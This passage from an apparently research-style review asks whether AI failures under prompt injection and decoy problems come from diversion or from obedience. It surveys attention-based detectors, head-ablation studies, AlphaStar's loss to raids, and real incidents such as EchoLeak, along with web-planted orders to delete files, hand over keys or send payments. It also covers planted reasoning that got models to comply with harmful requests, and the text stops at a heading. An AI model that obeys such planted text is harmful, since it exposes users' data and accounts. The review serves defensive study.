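Zhang and colleagues use the term "covert compliance" for cases where a model's reasoning shows it working on the decoy but its answer hides this. They found it in 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses. But at least one of the planted instructions told the model not to mention it, so the model may have hidden the work because it was following instructions.

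They also conclude that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to train reasoning, makes models easier to distract. Unless the labels in their table are swapped, their published figures show the reverse. With an arithmetic decoy, the model with this training scored 9.7% on general knowledge, while the one without it scored 0.7%.

All six models in the main comparison date from 2025. The newer tests by Kumar and colleagues and Su and colleagues show that decoy problems and stray instructions still affect later models, but neither compares a decoy combined with an order to the order alone. How much of the effect comes from obedience and how much from diversion may therefore differ in current models.

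### Confusion about who has authority

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that prompt injection works because models mistake the source of a text. A chat system labels each piece of text as coming from the user, from a tool such as a web browser, or from the model's own reasoning. The model should follow the user's instructions, treat a web page as data and rely on its own reasoning. But according to Ye and colleagues, models judge where text came from mainly by how it sounds. They therefore give a command on a web page the same authority as a user's instruction if it sounds like one.

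To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to recognise a text's role from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on the same passages under each label, so only the label could distinguish the roles. They then labelled real user messages as tool output. In four models, the probes assigned these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output.

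They also planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. Six models that had almost always refused such requests complied about 60% of the time on average. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When the researchers rewrote the arguments in a different style but kept their content, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is strong evidence that style affects whether the attack works.

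Another experiment is closer to the planted orders in the distractor injection study. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outsider. Across 1,000 attempts, the command stayed the same but the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored least like user text on the probes and 70% when it scored most like user text. This correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment that changed the style, because the surrounding text could affect both the probe scores and the agent's behaviour in other ways. The correlation still held when Ye and colleagues accounted for the role claimed in the surrounding text.

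This account explains why a plain order can do as much harm as one with a decoy problem. If a model mistakes the order for the user's, it complies without a decoy. The account also fits the finding that planted puzzles need a pretext, since the pretext makes the puzzle look like part of the user's task.

It does less to explain failures caused by text that contains no instruction, such as the additions in *Breaking Focus*. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) attributes distraction by irrelevant context to certain attention heads that give the relevant text too little weight.

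Zhang and colleagues put their attack in a separate class because it exploits the model's reasoning instead of just issuing a command. The strongest support for this comes from their tool-use results, where the decoy did substantial harm and a plain command did little.

On the authority account, a decoy problem could do harm by making the planted text more convincing, because a problem addressed to the model sounds more like a user's request than a bare order does. That doesn't readily explain why accuracy on tool use tended to fall as models wrote more tokens. Applying the role probes to planted orders with and without a decoy problem would help decide between the authority and diversion accounts. If the probe readings were the same but the decoy still lowered accuracy, the extra loss would be better evidence of diversion.

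## Measurements inside the models

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for diversion directly by measuring whether its attention moves to a decoy. They can also test whether that shift causes the failure by changing the attention or switching off the attention heads involved.

### How Attention Tracker works

The detector that Hung and colleagues built, Attention Tracker, measures how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to the original instruction. They chose the last token because it influences the output most directly. The method has five steps:

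1. Take 30 random sentences written by GPT-4 and pair them with a simple instruction to say a certain word.
2. Make an attacked copy of each by adding an order to ignore the previous instruction and say something else.
3. In every attention head, add up the weight that the last token gives to the tokens of the original instruction.
4. Keep only the heads that separate the two groups widely. The average for the clean prompts, minus four standard deviations, must exceed the average for the attacked prompts plus four standard deviations.
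5. For a new prompt, average the instruction's total weight over the heads that remain. If this focus score falls below a threshold, reject the prompt.

Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its weight in clean prompts and 20% in attacked ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. The two limits are then 48% and 36%, so the head passes. In Llama 3 8B, only about 0.3% of the heads passed, or roughly three out of 1,024.

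When a prompt contains an injected instruction, the focus score drops because these heads shift attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Hung and colleagues tested the detector on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

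| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection test | deepset test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt-Guard, a trained text classifier | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI's trained text classifier | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Asking the model whether the prompt is safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Checking whether the model still repeats a secret key | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

The detector beat the best earlier method by up to 3.1 points on the first test and up to 10 on the second. Its score depended heavily on the choice of heads. On the deepset test, Llama 3 scored 0.986 with the selected heads, 0.821 with all of them, and 0.869 when a stricter rule left about one head. The attacks were not adaptive, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector.

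When Hung and colleagues lengthened the data without adding an attack, the focus score fell only slightly, even though the instruction became a much smaller part of the prompt. Dilution therefore doesn't explain the drop seen during attacks. The content of the planted text must matter more than its length, as it would if the text captured the model's attention.

It is less clear that the lost attention causes the model to follow the injected instruction. Larger attention shifts correlate with more successful attacks, but only a handful of attack styles were compared. The detection scores show only that the heads respond when an injection is present, and a model can process an injected instruction without following it.

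In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate a ratio for each attention head by dividing the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data. They train one classifier on these ratios to predict whether the prompt contains an injection, and another to predict whether the model will follow it. The two predictions draw on different attention signals, so a shift in attention that reveals an injection does not necessarily determine the model's response.

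### Attention as a graph

A different approach uses the whole pattern of attention. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a method that turns attention into a graph to try to detect mistaken tool calls. Each token is a point, and the attention weight between two tokens is the strength of the link between them. The method ignores the direction of the links and combines the heads in a layer into one graph.

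The algebraic connectivity of such a graph is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and small if only weak links hold it together. *Spectral Guardrails*, a similarly titled 2026 paper on prompt injection, presents a proof that a successful injection must make this number collapse. The argument is that a successful injection and a healthy attention graph are mathematically incompatible, so the conclusion depends on how the proof defines each.

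A shift in attention alone isn't enough to produce the collapse. In a graph whose three points are the instruction, the planted order and the model's output, the output might give 90% of its attention to the instruction and 10% to the order in a clean state, and the reverse under attack. If the link between instruction and order stays the same, the second graph is the first with two labels swapped, so its connectivity is identical. The proof must therefore assume something more about a successful injection, such as that it cuts some tokens off from the others.

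The detector in the same paper reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.99 across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark where wording offered the fewest clues, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a classifier based on word frequencies. The lead of 0.014 is useful but small, so even this benchmark is largely solvable without looking inside a model. The detector also combines several measures from every layer, so its success doesn't directly test the claim about connectivity.

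### Moving the attention on purpose

An early experiment with images came closer to showing cause and effect. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked DETR, a transformer that finds objects in pictures. A transformer computes an attention score by comparing a query, which is a list of numbers from the token being updated, with a key, which is a list from a token that might supply information. The score tends to be higher when the key's direction is closer to the query's.

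DETR was vulnerable because the queries in the picture formed a cluster. Lovisotto and colleagues designed a small patch that moved one token's key toward that cluster, so that the token scored highly with all the queries at once. This drew the queries' attention to the patch, and DETR no longer detected the other objects in the picture.

This patch attack fits the definition of a diversion attack better than most prompt injections do. The patch contains no instruction to obey, and the objects are still in the picture. The researchers designed it to move the model's attention, and the model then failed. But the patch also adds visual content, which the model passes on to later layers, so the experiment doesn't prove that the lost attention caused the whole failure.

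Similar interventions on language models followed. *IterInject* (2026) examined 90 attacks, 28 of them successful, on an agent running Qwen3.5-27B. A handful of attention heads, mostly in layers 31 to 47, attended more to the successful injections than to the failed ones. Blocking all attention to the injected text in those layers made 9 of the 28 successful attacks fail. Blocking it in the early layers stopped 4, and in the last layers 3.

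The paper concludes that the planted text takes control of the model's output in the middle-to-late layers. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference between layers, and 19 attacks still worked with the attention blocked in the layers that seemed to matter most. Earlier layers could already have copied the planted order's content into other tokens before those layers.

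In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed attention throughout the model. They labelled each token as trusted or untrusted and gave every head adjustable gates that scale its attention to each kind. If a head splits its attention equally between a user's request and a planted instruction, a gate of 0.1 on the untrusted text changes the split to about 91% on the request and 9% on the planted instruction. Training adjusted only the gates, which total 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 21 billion parameters.

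An attacking model that learned by trial and error to rewrite its injections succeeded in up to 97% of attempts against the original GPT-OSS-20B and up to 10% against the gated version. The gates only slightly reduced accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.3% to 67.2%. This is strong evidence that redirecting attention can stop a model from following injected instructions.

Neither experiment, however, shows whether a planted order works by drawing attention away from the user's request or by being treated as a request itself. A head that can't attend to the order gets no information from it, so the order loses its effect in either case. To test the first explanation, researchers could restore only the attention that the user's request lost, taking it from other tokens and leaving attention to the planted text unchanged. If the model then returned to its task, the order probably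 worked by drawing attention away from the request.

### Heads that repeat the context

Some failures come from a model's tendency to repeat what the prompt has mentioned, even without an injected instruction. *Llama See, Llama Do* calls this tendency contextual entrainment. Once a token has appeared in the context, a model gives it a higher probability of coming next, even if it is a random word. The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

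A distracting word's probability rises by a large factor, but the absolute increase is often small. Putting a random word before a factual question made Llama-3.1-8B about ten times as likely to give that word as the answer. The word's probability was still only 0.35%, and the correct word's probability fell from 38% to 34%.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers attached an on-off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They then used a training procedure to search for a small set of heads that, when switched off, would raise the correct word's score relative to the distracting word's. They did this separately for 15 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries or the colours of fruit. The sets ranged from 30 to 110 heads, or 2.9% to 10.7% of the total.

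In one example, the context included the false statement that the capital of Germany is Moscow, and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's predictions. Switching off 36 attention heads lowered them to 53rd and 68th. Across the test on capitals, the distracting word had an average rank of 1,757 with no context, 38 with the context, and 1,290 with the context and the heads switched off.

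This shows that the heads cause much of the increase, and switching them off mostly restores the model's original ranking of words. But the correct capital ranked first in all of these conditions, so the intervention reduced the model's tendency toward a wrong answer without correcting any errors.

Removing the heads for capitals affected other tasks unevenly. Scores on arithmetic, spelling and translation changed by about three points at most when the researchers counted any answer in the top three as correct. For the other kinds of fact, the published top-three and top-ten scores after removal are identical, which suggests a copying error. When only the first choice counted, the average fell from 56% to 55%, but accuracy on which country a landmark is in fell from 72% to 54.5%, and accuracy on national languages rose from 37% to 60.3%. The researchers consider first-choice scores unstable,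 partly because some questions have several right answers.

The sets of heads aren't unique either. Five more searches on capitals found between 60 and 96 heads each. For any two searches, 32–55% of the heads found by either were found by both, compared with 3–5% expected by chance. Backup heads may be able to do the same job, so a head missing from one set may still play a part.

### What switching them off repairs

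*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) better tests whether these heads cause wrong answers. Liu and Chu found that 26 models tend to repeat whole sentences from the context, then switched off heads in six of them, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they identified a set of heads for each of 16 kinds of fact, and a shared set of the heads that appeared in at least half of those 16.

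The table gives averages over the six models. The context is a true statement about something other than the subject of the question. The first column of figures shows how much the context raises the per-token log-probability that the model repeats it. A rise of 2.02 makes each token about 7.5 times as likely.

| Heads switched off | Rise in log-probability of repeating | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without context |
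|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 60.7% | 77.5% |
| Random set of the same size as the shared set | 2.01 | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| Set for that kind of fact | 0.05 | 62.1% | 70.7% |
| Shared set (2–4% of heads) | 1.11 | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The context lowered the models' accuracy by 16.8 points, and switching off the shared heads recovered only 3.8. Switching off the separate sets almost eliminated repetition but recovered only 1.4 points, though it also did more general damage to the model. Repetition therefore seems to account for a modest part of the failures caused by the context. Liu and Chu say the shared heads can be removed without hurting performance. This is roughly true of the instruction-tuned models, but the base version of Gemma lost 8.7 points without them on questions with no context.

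Repetition may also matter less in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the log-probability of a repeated opinion rose by 3.91 in the smallest model and by 3.35 in one with 32 billion parameters. Over the same range, the context's effect on the probability of sentences it didn't contain grew. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of a text's topic and style. If so, removing the heads that repeat words would leave much of the context's influence in place.

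### Whether attention explains behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much an attention weight can explain. Hung and colleagues attribute a model's compliance to the attention shift they measured, and *IterInject* describes a competition for attention in which the model complies once the planted text passes a threshold. Others object that a large weight does not necessarily mean a large influence.

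A head multiplies each token's weight by a list of numbers, called a value, that carries the token's information. A token with 90% of the weight and a value of size 0.01 contributes 0.009, while one with 10% of the weight and a value of size 1 contributes 0.1. In practice, heads often put a lot of weight on tokens that have little content and contribute little, such as the marker at the start of a text, apparently because the weights must add up to 1.

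A small share of attention can also have a large effect. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests (2026)* measured attention to the word that named a prompt's true topic. Only 6–8% of that attention came from the positions just before the model began its answer, but in a 7-billion-parameter model this share accounted for most of the causal effect.

An attack can shift a model's attention just as much when it fails as when it succeeds. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested harmful requests surrounded by text meant to make a model comply. The surrounding text drew the same amount of attention overall whether or not the model complied. Adjusting the attention of important heads had weak and inconsistent effects, but switching off selected heads reduced compliance and left ordinary behaviour mostly intact. *IterInject* did find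 a difference in attention between successful and failed attacks, but only in a few heads, so a broad measure could easily miss it.

*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) found a similar gap between attention and results in automatic grading. Three warnings reduced the model's attention to an order planted in a student's answer by 28%, 32% and 54.5%, but a warning that received more attention didn't necessarily suppress the attack better. The researchers suggest that some warnings have less chance to affect how the model first interprets the order, however much attention they get afterwards.

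Long harmless material can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) attributes this partly to diluted attention.

Attention weights are good evidence of where a head draws information from, but only weak evidence of why the model acted as it did. They are enough for a detector, which needs only a reliable sign of an attack, but explaining the model's behavior also requires an intervention.

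### Where the model settles on an action

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, replaced a model's whole internal state at one point in its processing to see whether its behaviour changed. They took runs in which the model had obeyed an injection and substituted the average state from runs in which it had resisted. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the substitution had almost no effect before layer 19. At layer 24, it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. In four other models, the effect was also small in the early layers and peaked in roughly the last third of the network.

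A simple classifier could detect from the first layer whether the prompt contained an attack. The attacks and the ordinary questions used different words, which helps explain this result. Still, this information was available long before the point where changing the model's internal state changed its behaviour.

Replacing only the attention heads' contribution at layer 24 reversed 21.4% of cases, while replacing the full state reversed 90.5%. The signal to comply had mostly arrived from earlier layers, where attention may or may not have produced it. For injections hidden in retrieved documents, which are closer to the decoys in this report, substituting the average resistant state worked no better than substituting random numbers (43.3% of cases for both).

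In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent instructions differently from data, the distinction that matters to the authority-confusion account. They trained classifiers on prompts that used the same command in both roles. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.924 even when they reversed the link between quotation marks and role, so it wasn't just detecting the punctuation.

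The researchers then took two requests, one about the weather and one for a sum, and swapped the component of the model's internal state along this instruction-or-data direction between them. In layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the tool in 82–98% of cases. Both requests were genuine user instructions with the same role, so the component must carry information about more than authority.

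A second, more direct test gives the authority account some causal support. Reducing the same component at layer 24 lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B from 46% to 26% without affecting its accuracy on legitimate tasks. A smaller model showed no clear effect. The account doesn't require the planted text to take any processing away from the user's task.

### Different heads, and the missing measurement in Go

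The heads found in these studies are probably not all the same kind. Attention Tracker's heads attend to the original instruction, but less so during an attack. Entrainment heads raise the probability of words from the context, whether or not the prompt contains an instruction. Attention Tracker's heads number about three in Llama 3 8B, and entrainment heads number between 30 and 110 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same total number of heads, so the smaller group could be part of the larger one. But switching off entrainment heads makes a model repeat distractors less, while switching off heads that attend to the user's instruction might make it follow that instruction less well.

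The studies also selected heads differently. Hung and colleagues chose Attention Tracker's heads because their attention shifts during an attack, but did not test how those heads affect the answer. The entrainment studies chose heads by their effect on the answer, whether or not their attention shifted. Researchers could test how far the two groups overlap in function by switching off Attention Tracker's heads and measuring how the entrainment heads divide their attention during an injection.

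For Go programs, the closest counterpart to attention would be the search's visit counts, which Lan and colleagues didn't report for their added stones. The main internal measurement of KataGo is the response of certain channels in layer 26 to a closed ring. It concerns how the network represents a position, not how the search divides its visits, so it is more like the classifiers that detect a text's role than like a measurement of attention.

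An intervention should have fewer side effects in Go than in a language model. In a language model, switching off an attention head removes everything the head does, and masking a passage prevents the model from reading it. In Go, researchers can force the search to examine the neglected move without changing the board or the network. Combined with visit counts, this test could give more direct evidence of diversion than any of the attention studies.

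## Diversion reported in matches and deployed systems

Outside controlled tests, a failure usually happens once, and observers explain it afterwards. Many explanations involve distraction, as the press accounts of Pelrine's wins against KataGo did, but few include evidence of what the system was processing.

### The StarCraft match that AlphaStar lost

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. MaNa beat a new version in a live game in January 2019.

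MaNa flew a few strong units into AlphaStar's base in a transport, attacked, and flew them out when the defenders came. AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around to deal with these raids. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), the commentator Artosis said during the game that MaNa could gain an advantage by continuing to lure AlphaStar back. Synced reports that AlphaStar kept repeating this mistake while its economy fell behind.

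The raids clearly diverted an army, but it is harder to say whether they diverted any processing, because AlphaStar doesn't search through future moves and so has no limited number of search visits for the raids to use up. At each step, its neural network takes in a list of visible units and produces a command.

Earlier versions saw every visible unit on the map at once, but the version that lost saw only about a screenful at a time and had to choose where to look. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes human players as managing an "economy of attention" in this way. If the raids kept the program looking at its own base, it may have neglected the rest of the map. Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) gives this idea some support, noting that the losing version seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split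 its army.

In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?*, Ars Technica suggested that the camera made AlphaStar play a little worse at everything, and doubted that it directly explained the poor response to the raids. The transport also kept moving out of range of AlphaStar's units, where the earlier versions couldn't have seen it either.

DeepMind found that a version of AlphaStar with the camera was almost as strong as one without it. But it measured strength by playing versions against each other, and, as Korzekwa points out, it isn't known whether any of them had learned to raid as MaNa did. A version could do well in those games and still defend poorly against a raid.

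The version that lost had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa calculated that versions with about that much training had lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa in December. He suspects the camera and the short training were the main causes of the loss, though he doesn't rule out a flaw that all the versions shared. David Silver, who co-led the project, said soon after the match that it was hard to tell which of these caused the loss.

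Misjudgement could also explain the loss. The raiding units could do real damage, so AlphaStar was right to send some defenders, but it made the mistake of sending nearly everything. A program that saw the whole map but overrated the danger would do the same, and would probably do it again at the next raid, since its network didn't change during the game.

The raids may not have decided the game. AlphaStar kept building Stalkers, a basic unit, while MaNa built up an army of Immortals, which are especially strong against them. MaNa later said the program lost because it tended not to build anything more advanced. If so, the raids mattered because they gave him time to build the better army.

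Some of this could still be checked, because DeepMind released replays of all eleven games, and a replay contains each player's commands. Korzekwa used the replays to compare AlphaStar's speed with that of human players. They could also show how many of AlphaStar's commands went to the raids and what it stopped doing during them. This would be the closest equivalent to a visit count for this match.

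Later in 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public servers. Korzekwa looked at replays from people who believed they had faced it. The suspected program sometimes trapped itself in its base behind its own buildings, kept using a plan that wasn't working, or crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a cleverly placed enemy. Only the last looks like a response to a decoy. The others suggest that the program adapted badly to unfamiliar situations, which would also explain its response to the raids.

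The final version, which DeepMind described in a second *AlphaStar* post (2019), trained against opponents designed to expose its weaknesses. It played through a camera view, had stricter limits on its speed, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. The ranking doesn't show whether the program had learned to leave part of its army in place during a raid.

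### Planted instructions in products

The best-documented failures of language-model products are prompt injections. In most of them, the system seems to have followed the injected instruction, with no sign that it was distracted.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, became public in June 2025. The attacker emails the user instructions meant for Copilot. When Copilot later reads the mailbox to help the user, it follows those instructions and sends the attacker files from the user's work accounts. The user doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Hive Security calls it the first attack of this kind demonstrated on a deployed AI product.

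This attack does not require Copilot to neglect the user's request, since it could summarise the mailbox perfectly and still leak the files. Aim Labs, the security team that found the flaw, described filling the email with sections on common office subjects so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Because an assistant retrieves only a limited amount of text, such an email could push out a relevant document, but the theft does not depend on this.

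A second case involves AI systems that review advertisements. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, reported planted instructions on live websites. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, these included the first case the team had seen of someone using planted text to get past an AI ad reviewer. This could be diversion if the text drew the reviewer's attention away from signs of fraud, but it would be obedience if the text told the reviewer to approve the advertisement, which is an easier way to get the same result.

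Unit 42 also found a page with 24 injection attempts. The attacker may have meant to swamp the rest of the page with planted text, or may have repeated the attempts because the model only had to obey one of them.

Broader surveys of the web also found mostly instructions to AI systems. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two reports from April 2026. Google searched an archive that collects 2–3 billion pages a month, and the security company Forcepoint looked for suspicious phrases on public websites. Some of the planted text was harmless, such as an instruction to "tweet like a bird". Other pages contained instructions for AI agents to delete files or hand over secret keys, and one included step-by-step instructions for a PayPal payment.

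One of Forcepoint's examples combined an attempt to send money to a donation link with the word "ultrathink", which Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has treated as a request for more reasoning. If the word had that effect here, the model would do more processing on the attacker's text, but to carry out the attacker's instruction rather than to delay the user's task. Forcepoint regarded the word as a way to make the text more persuasive.

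Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools. These surveys counted attempts, such as text planted on a page to make an agent delete files, and did not measure whether any agent complied.

Researchers mostly publish demonstrations of attacks that work. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days that July, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. This is good evidence that the products were vulnerable, but it can't show how often attacks succeed or how many of the failures in ordinary use come from diversion.

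Developers publish attack success rates, but these generally count how often an attacker gets the system to do something it shouldn't. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, working in a browser against an attacker that adapted its attempts. Such a rate can miss diversion completely, because planted puzzles like those in *OverThink* can waste reasoning without changing the answer, which would count as a successful defence.

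To detect diversion in a product, a developer would need to record how many reasoning tokens and tool calls the system used on the planted material, then run the same task without it. Public incident reports rarely include these counts and almost never include the comparison run. They usually describe what the system did, which is enough to fix a leak, or to identify obedience when the system carries out a specific order that only the attacker gave. Diversion leaves less distinctive signs, such as a slow answer or an overlooked document, so it may happen more often than the published incidents suggest.

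### Decoys that defenders use

Some of the clearest attempts at diversion come from people defending their own websites and networks against AI systems.

One site in Google's survey told AI readers to ignore everything else on the page and repeat the word "squid" as often as possible. According to the researchers, quoted in *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), the site also tried to lure AI readers to another page, which sent an endless stream of text. The researchers thought the owner might be hoping to waste the AI system's resources or make it time out.

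The endless page is a decoy that works by exhausting a program's resources. It should be easy to defend against, since a program can stop loading a page after a fixed time or amount of text. The researchers described the trap but gave no example of a system caught in it.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced a similar defence called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When it detects a crawler (a program that follows links and copies pages) collecting material without permission, it can add hidden links that lead to a series of AI-generated pages. These pages contain real facts, mostly about science, that are unrelated to the site the crawler is copying. Human visitors don't see the links, so anything that follows several of them is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare uses this to identify similar bots.

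This wastes a crawler's time and bandwidth, but it doesn't necessarily divert an AI model. Many crawlers are simple programs that follow whatever links they find, and a model may see the pages only months later, in training, if at all. Cloudflare's announcement included no figures for how much crawling the maze absorbed or how many real pages it protected, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from wasting crawlers' time and how much from identifying the crawlers.

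*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, which uses decoys against AI systems that break into computers. Mantis sets up fake services that look easy to attack. When an intruder controlled by a language model connects to one, Mantis hides instructions in the replies. These can send the intruder into an endless fake file system, or get it to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis defeated the automated attacks in more than 95% of trials.

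Mantis combines several of the mechanisms in this report. The fake service attracts the intruder by looking like a promising target, and the endless file system exhausts its budget. But the counterattack depends on the intruder obeying hidden instructions, so the 95% figure doesn't show how well a decoy would work by itself. Running the same fake services with and without the hidden instructions would separate the effect of the decoy from that of the instructions, and counting the intruder's commands would show how much of its effort each one absorbed.

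Other defensive injections make direct requests instead of using a decoy. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been prompting AI agents for local data and their operating instructions as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company said it would stop. An agent that complied might still have had plenty of processing left for its task.

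### Floods of false alarms

Security teams have long faced a form of diversion that doesn't depend on AI. Their software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, and people then decide which alerts are real. An attacker can set off many false alerts to keep those people busy during the actual attack.

In a very simple form of exhaustion, an attacker sets off more alerts than a team can examine. Suppose the team can examine 200 alerts a day and normally receives 150, so it examines them all. If the attacker sets off another 3,850 and the team picks which to examine at random, a real alert has only a 5% chance of being reviewed that day. The detection software still works, and the real alert is still in the queue, but the team will probably run out of time before reaching it.

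Detection software can also be overloaded and begin to skip traffic when there is too much to inspect, even if none of the extra traffic looks suspicious. For the people reading alerts, only traffic that sets off an alarm adds to the load, so overloading them requires hard distractors.

Detectors can produce a flood of false alarms even without an attacker. When Google searched the web for prompt injections, an overwhelming number of its detections were false. Many came from research papers, security articles and educational posts that quoted injections to explain them. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless pages would raise two million false alarms over two billion such pages.

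A flood of false alarms can also succeed through misjudgement. After hundreds of them, an analyst may open the real alert, assume it is also false and close it. Hiring more analysts wouldn't necessarily prevent this. From outside, misjudgement looks the same as exhaustion because the attack gets through either way, but the team can often distinguish them by checking its records to see whether anyone opened the alert.

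## Trials of more computation, retraining and new architectures

More computation should help if a decoy keeps an AI system from examining a threat. Retraining or redesigning the network is meant to fix how the system judges the threat. Each of these defences has stopped some known attack, but it is harder to establish whether it would also stop an attack designed to get around it.

### More search in Go

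The loop attack beat KataGo in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more visits, the attack won 82% of games at one million and 72% at ten million. About 2,400 times as much search therefore removed only a quarter of the attacker's wins. They played 50 games at each of the two higher visit counts, so the true rate at ten million could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. Few people could use this defence, because a move with ten million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

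More search didn't help the attacker either. The attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits than that may have made it slightly worse.

Search does stop some attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against a version of KataGo that they had hardened. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A player can avoid losing to it by not filling the last liberty of their own group. A modest search is probably enough because the attacker punishes this mistake on the next move, whereas the original loop attack sets traps that take more moves.

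Extra search makes a Go program stronger in general, so Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly it improves a program's play against the attacker with how quickly it improves play against a copy of the program that has a fixed search budget. If the program improves much more slowly against the attacker, search isn't correcting the weakness efficiently. All of their defended programs failed this test against the strongest attackers, though they did fairly well against some weaker ones.

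### More reasoning in language models

The most favourable results for extra computation come from OpenAI. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort. In the main tests, the prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7.

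One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer blocks worked better, but for any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The success rate also fell towards zero with more reasoning in most tests where the attacker planted instructions in a web page. The researchers hadn't trained the models against any of these attacks.

Some of the attacks were adaptive. In one, a second language model had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. In another, the researchers directly optimised the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which an ordinary user of the service can't do. More reasoning helped against both, although the second attack could still succeed when it controlled enough tokens. Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average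 of 11 attempts at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest.

Extra reasoning made little difference when the policy was ambiguous. Attackers could rewrite a harmful request to look like a request for general information, and it was often unclear whether answering broke the policy.

In some tests, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. With very little computation, o1-mini seemed unable to follow the attacker's instruction to multiply its answer by 7. It needed some reasoning to follow the instruction, and more to recognise that it should ignore it.

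**Attackers can also target how much a model reasons.** Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though the prompt had much less effect on o1-preview. A developer could monitor for this, since unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

They call the opposite attack "nerd sniping", which traps the model in long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest level of effort, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The long reasoning may not have caused the failures, because a harder problem could cause both. But the attacking language model sometimes produced distracting attacks on its own, and the puzzles in *OverThink* show that an attacker can lengthen reasoning on purpose.

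*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra reasoning makes smaller open models more robust too. But if the attacker can see the model's intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently makes the model less robust, perhaps because a longer text gives it more chances to reveal something it shouldn't.

### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

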